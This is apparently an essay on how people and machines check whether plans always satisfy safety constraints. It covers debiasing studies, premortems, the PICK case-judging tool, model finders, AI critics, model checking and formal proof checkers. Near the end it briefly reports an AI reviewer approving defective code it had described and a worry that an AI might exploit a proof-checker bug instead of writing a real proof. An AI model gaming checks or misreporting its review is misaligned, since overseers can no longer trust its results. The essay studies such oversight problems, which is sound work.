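Several experiments have tried to stop people from accepting conclusions that are merely possible by telling them to accept a conclusion only if it definitely follows, and to answer "not valid" if they are not absolutely sure. A 1992 experiment by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues suggested that such instructions could overcome belief bias, but *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) found that the bias persisted, even in an exact repeat of the earlier procedure. In a third experiment, more elaborate instructions that did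 not mention logical necessity reduced the bias. Overall, the paper concluded that instructions can weaken belief bias but not eliminate it.

Even that may be too generous. Crane reports that Heit and Rotello repeated the experiment in 2014 with a signal detection analysis, and found that the instructions changed people's threshold for calling an argument valid but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This is unsurprising, because telling people to say "not valid" whenever they are unsure is telling them to use a stricter threshold.

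Crane then gave 96 people 16 syllogisms each, with either the standard instructions or the stricter ones. The stricter instructions made people less confident but had no detectable effect on discrimination, threshold or response time. People with higher scores on a test of cognitive ability did not benefit either. An experiment of this size could have missed a small improvement, but instructions would need to produce a large one to fix oversight.

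In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues agree that earlier attempts often failed or did not replicate, but they report that a subtle change to the wording of the task greatly improved accuracy. They focused on what the instructions communicate rather than on people's analytical ability. If they are right, some apparent failures of logic are misunderstandings of the question. A reviewer asked "is this plan safe?" might likewise think the question is about what will normally happen.

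### Teaching people a procedure

People seem to benefit more from being told which possibilities to work out. Yang and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, returned to the puzzle about plastic beads, in which exactly one of two statements is true. The first is that some of the beads are not red, and the second is that none are. The question this time was whether it is possible that no red bead is plastic. Most people say yes, wrongly. The remedy was to tell people to work out two cases:

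1. The first statement is true and the second is false. Some of the plastic beads are then not red and some are, so some red beads are plastic.
2. The second statement is true and the first is false. None of the plastic beads are then red, yet all of them are, which is impossible.

Only the first case remains, so the answer is no. With this instruction, people no longer did worse on these problems than on the control problems. The instruction should also help people check a plan that contains an exclusive choice, but a plan with ten independent choices of this kind has 1,024 combinations to work out.

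Training people to search for counterexamples has produced the largest reported gains. In a Spanish experiment, 189 students aged 15 to 18 wrote their own conclusions to syllogisms and marked each one as "necessarily" or "probably" valid. Half of the groups then received two phases of this training, with a test after each phase, while the control groups solved the same problems without training. Performance improved by 60% in the trained groups and fell by 1% in the control groups. On the final test of only difficult syllogisms, the youngest trained students got 63% right, compared with 13% for the oldest untrained students. Trained students also became more likely to mark their correct conclusions as necessary.

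A stricter threshold is unlikely to explain such a large gain, because students had to produce the right conclusion whenever there was one. But the control groups received no alternative lessons, so the gain might have come from good teaching about syllogisms in general rather than from counterexamples in particular. The tests also used the kind of problem the students had just practised, which is very different from reviewing a robot's plan. *Executive functions and improvement of thinking* describes a later programme that combines counterexample search with lessons on consistency and necessity, and with exercises for the mental processes that reasoning requires.

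Shorter training can help too. Crane describes a 2009 study in which Prowse-Turner and Thompson taught people to draw diagrams of syllogisms and gave them five to practise on. The trainees then did better on 16 new syllogisms and were less likely to call a merely possible conclusion necessary. They also became better at estimating how well they had done overall, but not at knowing which answers were wrong. A reviewer with the same limitation might know that some of their approvals are mistaken without knowing which to check again.

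Lessons in logic alone may not be enough. In an experiment by Moutier and Houdé, also described by Crane, people had to avoid judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. Explaining the logic helped little. People improved when the experimenter also explained why the tempting answer was misleading and had them repeat the explanation until they understood it. A similar approach for plans might be to warn reviewers that finding a route that works will make them want to stop looking. Nobody in the robot studies received such a warning, and having to draw routes did not significantly improve accuracy.

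### Showing people a rival conclusion

People may also reconsider when someone disagrees with them. Sacco and Bucciarelli (2008), in *The role of cognitive and socio-cognitive conflict in learning to reason*, tested this in two experiments, each with 20 psychology students in Turin. The students drew a conclusion from each pair of premises, then saw a different conclusion and chose between the two. The second conclusion was correct if the student's own was wrong, and a common mistake if the student had solved a hard syllogism correctly.

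In the first experiment, the share of correct answers to hard syllogisms rose from 43% to 57% when the experimenter said that the rival answer had been picked by chance, and from 49% to 60% when it supposedly came from another participant. The two gains did not differ significantly. Students abandoned about 30% of their wrong answers and fewer than 10% of their right ones, so they weren't changing their minds at random.

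They still kept about 70% of their wrong answers when shown the right one. The design favoured changing one's mind. A student who always took the rival conclusion in the chance condition would also have scored 57%, without any reasoning. No group reconsidered its answers without seeing a rival conclusion, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look. An organisation reviewing a real plan doesn't know when the reviewer is wrong, so it can't arrange for the rival conclusion to be right in those cases.

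### Trying harder

Crane's review gives little reason to expect that more effort alone will make people reason better. Paying people for good answers has generally failed to reduce errors of this kind, and has sometimes made their judgments worse. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) found that people reasoned less accurately when the text was in a hard-to-read font, which some researchers had hoped would make them slow down and think. A later set of 16 attempts to reproduce the supposed benefit on another reasoning test found only that people took longer.

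Changing the question may be more promising. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one. Belief bias disappeared in the first two experiments. A general reluctance to say "valid" doesn't help here, because people must choose one of the two arguments. An organisation could test a training course the same way, by showing reviewers pairs of plans and asking which one contains a planted flaw. Real plans don't come in such pairs, though, and two competing plans may both be unsafe.

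### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that many biased judgments occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. According to Crane, prompting people to consider the opposite worked better than telling them to be unbiased. The prompt gives them something new and specific to think about, which an instruction to be unbiased does not.

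People who check a universal claim by considering its opposite can pick the wrong opposite. The opposite of "the robot never enters the loading bay" is that it enters at least once. A reviewer who instead imagines a robot that keeps driving into the bay will find the idea absurd and dismiss it. It is better to ask how the robot could get in even once.

Something similar has worked in the 2-4-6 task, where people try to discover a rule about sequences of numbers. Crane cites a 1984 study in which telling people to look for sequences that would refute their guess improved their performance. But those people could try a sequence and learn at once whether it obeyed the rule, while a reviewer with only a written plan gets no such feedback.

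### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, goes a step further by having a team explain what did go wrong with a plan, rather than what might. As *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it, the leader tells the team that their plan has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out their reasons, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

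This suits universal claims well. A team could be told that the robot entered the bay last night and asked to explain how. Treating the failure as a fact might also stop people from dismissing it as implausible, which they seemed to do when they imagined their own tasks going badly.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened produced about 30% more reasons for it. Klein described this result as people becoming 30% better at correctly identifying reasons, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

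Thinking of more reasons of the same kind helps very little. Someone who imagines ten random routes for the warehouse robot has a 1.0% chance of including an unsafe one, and imagining 30% more routes would raise that to 1.3%. To help much, the premortem would have to make people think of different kinds of routes, such as odd detours. It may do this to some extent. In one comparison with 82 participants, it produced more reasons than asking for the worst case, and the reasons were spread differently across categories.

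Most experiments on the premortem have measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident in the plan, and neither result shows whether the students could tell a bad plan from a good one.

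People may also learn of a danger and do little about it. In studies of 2,345 people in total, Gandhi (2021) found that the premortem reduced overconfidence but did not make people more likely to act to improve their results. It also made them more inclined to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that named an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, but few teams simplified their designs.

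A field experiment with 52 army cadets is more encouraging because it measured how teams performed after planning. Teams that used the premortem committed fewer fouls in their exercises than teams that used the standard military method, and they did not spend longer planning.

### People who look for trouble professionally

The closest test of whether the premortem finds real flaws is in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the method. Collins describes an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Each team was trained in either brainstorming or the premortem and had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes.

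The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Premortem teams identified more of them. They also listed more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible, without knowing which method each team had used. This is better evidence than a drop in confidence, but the teams only assessed a plan that had already run into trouble, so the experiment can't show how often the method would lead people to reject a sound plan.

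None of these experiments asked auditors, security testers or other professionals to judge whether a plan would always respect a constraint. They might do better than students because they know how systems in their field have failed before. Expert software testers, for example, relied less on inputs that ought to work. But familiarity with formal logic helped only a little in the capture-the-flag study, and professionals may miss failures unlike those they have seen.

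Another useful habit of security testers is reporting a problem together with the steps that reproduce it. If plan reviewers had to do the same, they would name a specific route into the loading bay, and a colleague could check whether the plan allows it. This would keep reviewers from rejecting many safe plans on suspicion alone, but they would still need to remember that failing to find a route doesn't prove that none exists.

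## Does it help to show people the cases that matter?

The remedies in the last section require reviewers to think of the cases themselves. A machine could instead supply the cases, and the reviewer would only have to judge whether each one is acceptable. This seems promising because the programmers who looked for hidden defects were good at recognising a revealing case once they had one. How well it works depends largely on which cases the machine supplies.

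### Choosing a formula by judging cases

Many people would overlook the missing G in the earlier rule about stopping for a person in the aisle, but most would notice the problem if they saw a run where someone walks into the aisle at the third moment and the robot keeps driving. Only the formula with G forbids this run, so a person's verdict on the run shows which formula is wrong.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that automates this process. The user describes a rule in words, and an AI model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four. PICK then works as follows:

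1. It groups candidates that mean the same thing, so that they count as one.
2. It computes two cases on which the remaining candidates disagree.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure".
4. If the user accepts a case, each candidate that allows it gets an upvote and each candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. If the user rejects a case, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
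5. PICK eliminates any candidate with two downvotes and returns to step 2, until one candidate or none is left.

The winner also needs at least one upvote, so a candidate can't win just because the user rejected all the others.

In the paper's main example, the user wants a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings of characters are allowed. This one should match Unix file paths, which give the locations of files. The AI model writes four candidates, R1 to R4, and PICK shows the user two paths at a time.

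| Path | User's verdict | Candidates that allow it | Total downvotes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | R1, R4 | R2 has 1, R3 has 1 |
| ../a/ | Accept | R2, R4 | R1 has 1, R2 has 1, R3 has 2 |
| /a | Accept | R1, R4 | R1 has 1, R2 has 2, R3 has 3 |
| // | Reject | R1 | R1 has 2, R2 has 2, R3 has 3 |

The second path eliminates R3, the third eliminates R2, and the fourth eliminates R1. This leaves R4 after four short judgments, without the user having to read a formula.

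PICK requires two downvotes to eliminate a candidate because every case a user misjudges gives the correct candidate a downvote. If a user misjudges 10% of cases and sees eight, the correct candidate has a 57% chance of being eliminated when one downvote is enough, and a 19% chance when two are required. If two candidates differ on only one case, PICK lowers the threshold to one so that this case can still decide between them.

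### How well people did with PICK

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people they recruited online, with 50 in each condition. One group chose from a list of candidates and could answer that none was correct. The other two groups used PICK, one with the list on screen and one without it. The first four problems below involved regular expressions, and the last three involved access policies, which are rules about who may do what with which files or equipment.

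| Problem | List only | PICK with list | PICK without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People did better with PICK on every problem, but some of the gains could be due to chance. The gains on variable names and the technology policy were not statistically significant, with or without the list. The gain on times was significant only without the list, and the gain on the gradebook policy only with it.

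People who worked from the list often missed unusual cases. In the first problem, every second letter had to be a b, and 19 of the 50 people chose a pattern that wrongly excluded words with an odd number of letters. Thirteen people in this group said they often used regular expressions, but none of them solved both this problem and the one about dates.

The dates problem is the most like a safety review, because the right answer was to reject all four candidate patterns. Of the 50 people given only a list, 32 chose a wrong pattern. About two thirds of PICK users eliminated all four.

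This result may overstate PICK's benefit, because someone who judges cases carelessly will also tend to eliminate every candidate. In the access policy study, where one candidate was always correct, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the other group to end up with none, although the researchers did not test whether this difference was significant. For a safety rule, rejecting every candidate is usually a better mistake than accepting a faulty one, since the engineer then has to try again. PICK also saves the user's earlier verdicts and applies them to the new candidates.

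In the temporal logic study, people with no assumed knowledge of the logic judged runs of coloured lights. The candidate formulas, some correct and some incorrect, came from trained people in two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues. PICK users reached the right formula 56% of the time, while the trained participants in those studies had been right 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems.

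But the trained participants had to write a formula themselves, whereas PICK always had the correct one among its candidates. And PICK users did significantly better on only one of the three problems, which asked for red to be on exactly once. A fairer test would give trained people the same list of formulas to choose from.

These cases were also easy to judge. Most were short strings, single requests for access, or sequences of a few lights. People who found the right temporal formula typically judged between 8 and 16 cases. By contrast, one run of a warehouse robot could involve hundreds of steps and several moving people. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because people find it hard to tell whether a query's output is right.

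### Small counterexamples and near misses

PICK's users know what they want and have to find the formula that expresses it. A reviewer may instead have one specification and need to find what is wrong with it. Programs called model finders (the term comes from logic, not AI) can help by producing examples that obey a set of rules, or counterexamples to a claim about those rules. They usually show the first one they find, so researchers have proposed more principled choices, such as the smallest counterexample.

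*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested some of these ideas on about 60 students taking a logic course. The students studied a program that was supposed to free unused memory but failed when pieces of memory referred to one another in a circle. They had to write a rule forbidding such circles. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples, which drew attention to a piece of memory that referred to itself. The other group saw only the largest, which included longer circles.

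Many students gave up on these displays and went back to the ordinary output. Among those shown the smallest counterexamples, 28 of 35 did so. Of the 7 who continued, only 3 wrote a rule that forbade every circle, and another 3 forbade only memory that referred to itself. Among those shown the largest counterexamples, 10 of 25 gave up. Of the 15 who continued, only 2 forbade every circle, and another 5 forbade only memory that referred to itself.

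These groups are too small to show which display is better, but the mistake matters for safety reviews. A counterexample proves that a specification is faulty, but it doesn't show how far the fault extends. In the earlier grid example, a reviewer might see the robot wait in row 2 and then move down beside its opponent. If the reviewer then forbids waiting, the robot can still double back and lose in the same way.

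Danas and colleagues also tried highlighting the rules responsible for an outcome. In one puzzle, the software highlighted only the correct rule, yet 46% of people, all of whom had passed a training test, blamed a different one.

Cases that break the rules can be useful too. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, asked people to work out hidden rules from 12 examples. Some people saw only examples that obeyed the rules. Others saw a set in which four of the 12 were near misses, which broke only one rule and were labeled as invalid. Everyone then judged whether eight new examples were valid.

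In a puzzle about the rules of a dinner party, people who had seen near misses judged 84% of new examples correctly, compared with 69% for those who had not. People who had seen near misses also scored higher in two other puzzles (77% compared with 69%, and 76% compared with 72%), but these differences could be due to chance. Showing several valid examples side by side did not help.

People also had to pick out the hidden rules from a list of eight general statements, a task closer to judging a universal claim. Seeing near misses made no detectable difference to their scores on this test. In a fourth, more complicated puzzle about the layout of a town, people who saw near misses did no better than chance on either test.

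Near misses may be more useful for finding rules that are too strict. A reviewer who sees only permitted runs can come across the dangerous runs that an overly loose specification allows, but will never see the useful runs that an overly strict one forbids. However, a machine creates a near miss by breaking an existing rule, so near misses will not draw attention to forklifts if no rule mentions them.

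### Critics that point to a flaw

PICK and model finders need precise formulas, but many AI plans are written in ordinary language. An AI critic can read such a plan and point to a suspected flaw for a person to check. By 2024, critics had helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although they sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than people working alone, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT by itself.

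A critic can also narrow a reviewer's search. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who received an AI-written review tended to focus on the places it mentioned instead of looking for problems elsewhere. The AI review did not save them time or make them more confident.

More recent experiments have tested what a critic should show people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 88% of the time, and people working alone were right about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and people were more accurate. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's report.

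Showing people search results and quotations from websites, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help. The benefit and the harm largely cancelled out. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers had warned that an overall improvement can hide this kind of harm.

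The benefit of evidence disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with participants from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full report, with its verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate. An organisation that tests a critic on new reviewers would therefore need to test it again once the reviewers have had some practice.

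For a plan, evidence without a verdict might be a description of one run that leaves out the critic's opinion. The reviewer could then check whether the plan allows that run and whether the run is acceptable. Nobody in these experiments reviewed plans, so this is only a suggestion.

People may also benefit from seeing more than one possible answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. It rose by 17 percentage points when the model was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, but the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help mostly made people better at adopting correct answers, but a safety reviewer also needs to notice wrong ones.

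An experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people was slightly more encouraging. Reading GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

### False alarms

If a critic raises too many false alarms, people may stop checking them. A developer in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described missing real issues because of a flood of false positives. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for finding security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share confirmed as real flaws below 5%.

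Even a fairly accurate critic can raise mostly false alarms if unsafe plans are rare. Suppose a critic flags 90% of unsafe plans and 10% of safe ones. Half of its alarms are correct if one plan in 10 is unsafe, but only about 8% are correct if one in 100 is.

Requiring several critics to agree won't necessarily remove the false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to challenge the others, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Criticisms of plans could be tested too. Each critic could be required to name a specific run, and software could then discard any run the plan does not allow, as Hurley and colleagues' software did for the routes that people drew.

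The judge also has to check what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the model that gave the answer. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit. Human judges might respond differently.

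### When the critic finds nothing

A critic's silence is reassuring only if the critic would probably have noticed a problem. The earlier formula for an imperfect reviewer shows how reassuring it is. Suppose that one plan in ten is unsafe and that the critic wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

| Share of unsafe plans the critic flags | Chance that an unflagged plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
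| 50% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the critic flags safe and unsafe plans equally often, so its silence says nothing about whether a plan is safe.

An organisation could estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in plans, but the result may apply only to flaws of that kind. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that an AI reviewer caught all five textbook programming errors in every run. In a second experiment with less familiar kinds of error, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. For one function, the reviewer raised a plausible concern about the order of the data in all five reviews, but each time it missed the real error in how the function estimated values and declared the code correct.

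Suppose an organisation measures a detection rate of 90% with planted flaws, but half of the unsafe plans fail in unfamiliar ways that the critic never notices. The real detection rate is then 45%, and about 6.4% of the unflagged plans are unsafe rather than 1.2%.

AI critics may be particularly weak at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell AI agents how to work on a software project. About 25% of the human reviewers' comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments. Three AI reviewers given the same changes reproduced 1% to 4% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict, and an AI reviewer could have found other real problems, so these figures don't measure how often AI reviewers detect flaws in general.

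AI critics also find problems that people miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. One noted that an AI had found a serious error in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of how correct, important and well supported its criticisms were, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviews. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

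If several critics all miss the same flaws, their finding nothing is little more reassuring than one critic finding nothing. The same problem arises with judges who share the same errors.

People should also read a critic's full review, not just its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model approved 28 wrong code changes at one setting, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. The model may have treated the cases that the code got wrong as outside the task's requirements. Across the models and settings in the study, another 106 reviews approved wrong changes without raising a concern.

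### Dangers that no candidate reveals

PICK can miss important cases in a similar way, because it chooses cases on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate in the dates problem had left out 29 February, comparing them would never have produced that date. An AI model could also write several versions of the repaired grid specification that all allow the same 60 losing routes. The user could then correctly judge every case PICK showed them and still end up with an unsafe specification.

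PICK can keep generating cases when only one candidate is left, but it then has no rival to compare against when choosing which cases to show. Random cases would probably be enough on the small grid, because 60 of the 205 permitted routes lose and ten random routes would include a losing one about 97% of the time. They would be much less useful for the warehouse robot, whose unsafe routes are far rarer.

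More varied candidates would help. Prasad and colleagues suggest using different AI models, making small changes to a formula or adding versions that contain common misunderstandings. An engineer could also add a strict candidate, such as one that forbids all of the warehouse robot's odd-looking routes. It would differ from the original plan only on those routes, so PICK would draw its cases from them. But the engineer would first have to suspect that detours were a problem.

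No choice of cases helps if their descriptions leave out the danger. If the software represents the robot only by the position of its wheels, an engineer could inspect every possible route and never see the long pipes sticking out over the painted line.

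## Can a machine check every case instead?

Reviewers and AI critics examine cases one at a time, so they can stop before reaching a counterexample. Computers can check some universal claims without anyone choosing the cases. A program can follow every step a plan allows, or confirm an argument that covers all cases at once.

### Following every step

Model checking treats a plan as a set of states and the steps between them. (The "model" is a description of the system and its surroundings, not an AI model.) A program called a model checker follows every possible step from the first state, then does the same from each new state it reaches. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule being checked, it returns the path there as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the rule always holds.

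Suppose a gate separates the loading bay from an aisle, and cleaners can open or close it at any time. The plan lets the warehouse robot leave its dock only while the gate is closed. Once in the aisle, the robot takes the shortest open route to its next shelf, which can lead through the bay. If only one thing happens at a time, the plan has five states:

| State | Robot | Gate | Possible next states |
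|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | At the dock | Closed | 2, 3 |
| 2 | At the dock | Open | 1 |
| 3 | In the aisle | Closed | 1, 4 |
| 4 | In the aisle | Open | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | In the bay | Open | Rule broken |

The claim is that the robot never enters the bay. From state 1, the model checker finds states 2 and 3. State 2 leads only back to 1, but 3 leads to 4, and 4 leads to 5. The checker reports the path 1, 3, 4, 5, in which the robot leaves the dock while the gate is closed, a cleaner opens the gate, and the robot drives through. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the rule about leaving the dock sounds as if it deals with the gate.

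Suppose the engineer now forbids the robot to drive through the gate, which removes the step from 4 to 5. The search finds states 1 to 4, and every step from those states leads to another of them, so the robot never enters the bay. The robot and the cleaners can move among the four states in infinitely many orders, but the program has already checked every step they can take, so the result holds for every order.

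Model checkers can test liveness too. The repaired plan does not guarantee that the robot eventually returns to its dock, because the cleaners could open and close the gate forever while the robot stays in the aisle. A checker can show this by finding a loop between states 3 and 4, whereas no finite record of a real robot's movements could show that it never returns. If the engineer believes no cleaner would keep opening and closing the gate, they have to add that as an assumption, and the program can't check whether it is true.

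Checking states can take far less work than checking routes, because many routes pass through the same states. In the earlier example, ten moves gave 59,049 routes. If the floor has 100 squares and the robot can face in four directions, there are at most 4,400 states, each a combination of square, direction and number of moves made. With 20 moves, there are about 3.5 billion routes but at most 8,400 states. But extra details about the world can cancel this advantage. Each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is open, can double the number of states. Twenty such facts allow about a million states, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers can often handle large groups of states together, but some systems are still too big for them.

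In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used model checking on plans written by an AI. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 described driving tasks as numbered steps in English. Software turned the steps into a controller, and a model checker tested it against driving rules expressed in temporal logic. The researchers then trained Llama to prefer plans that satisfied more of them, which raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to over 90%. The method assumes that every action succeeds, for example that the car always slows down whenever the controller applies the brakes.

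The paper also contains a small example of how a model of the world can go wrong. It describes a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red, but then lists the steps in reverse, as green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green. This was only an illustration, but a model checker given those steps would prove things about a light that runs backwards, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

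Some plan checkers cover much less. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, built one and proved that it applies its definition of a valid plan correctly. But the plans it checks fix the start time and duration of every action, so each plan has only one case to check.

### Checking an argument

A program can't check a plan's states one by one if there are infinitely many, but a proof can still cover them all. Suppose a robot can be at any distance from the painted line around the bay, and its software never lets it cover more than half of the remaining distance in one step. If the robot is d metres from the line, it will be at least d/2 metres away after the next step. Half of a positive distance is still positive, so no step can take the robot from outside the line to the line. If the robot starts outside, it never reaches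 the line, however many steps it takes.

Most useful proofs are much longer than this. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

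Some proofs are too long for people to read, so they have to rely on a program to check them. The Riemann hypothesis is a universal claim about the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. It says that all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Computers had checked trillions of them without finding an exception, but one exception further out would still have refuted the claim. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. Someone who read a line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it.

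Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared the statement in Mathlib with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
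4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first of these required people to judge the mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Machines did the rest, and Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a second set of checks and an explanation of why the Lean theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

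People who rely on a proof this way have to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of bugs in Lean's core and other checkers, which powerful AI models had become good at finding. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a difficult proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Running several checkers helps because independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

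### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This trivial counterexample is easy to overlook because people don't have zero in mind when they discuss the theorem.

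People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may easily succeed. For example, without the G, a plan could satisfy the robot rule "if a person is in the aisle, the robot is stationary at the next step" by having the robot stop once at the start and never again.

AI systems now write formal statements as well as proofs, sometimes faster than people can check them. Xena describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional ones. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is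 right is that the AI proved it. A proof is good evidence for a famous theorem, because a slightly wrong version would probably be false and so impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence that a safety rule is stated correctly, because a wrong version may be easier to obey.

Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, so this figure doesn't measure translation errors. But someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think that Lean had confirmed the main result.

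### Saying what people want

Plans rarely come with an agreed statement of the kind mathematicians have for the Riemann hypothesis. *Beyond Spec Conformance* (Klimis, 2026) describes a hypothetical payment service that must return an error when someone tries to spend more than their balance. The service does so and passes all its tests, but another team's software then fails because the error isn't in the standard format. The company's style guide requires that format, but the specification for this part of the service didn't mention it.

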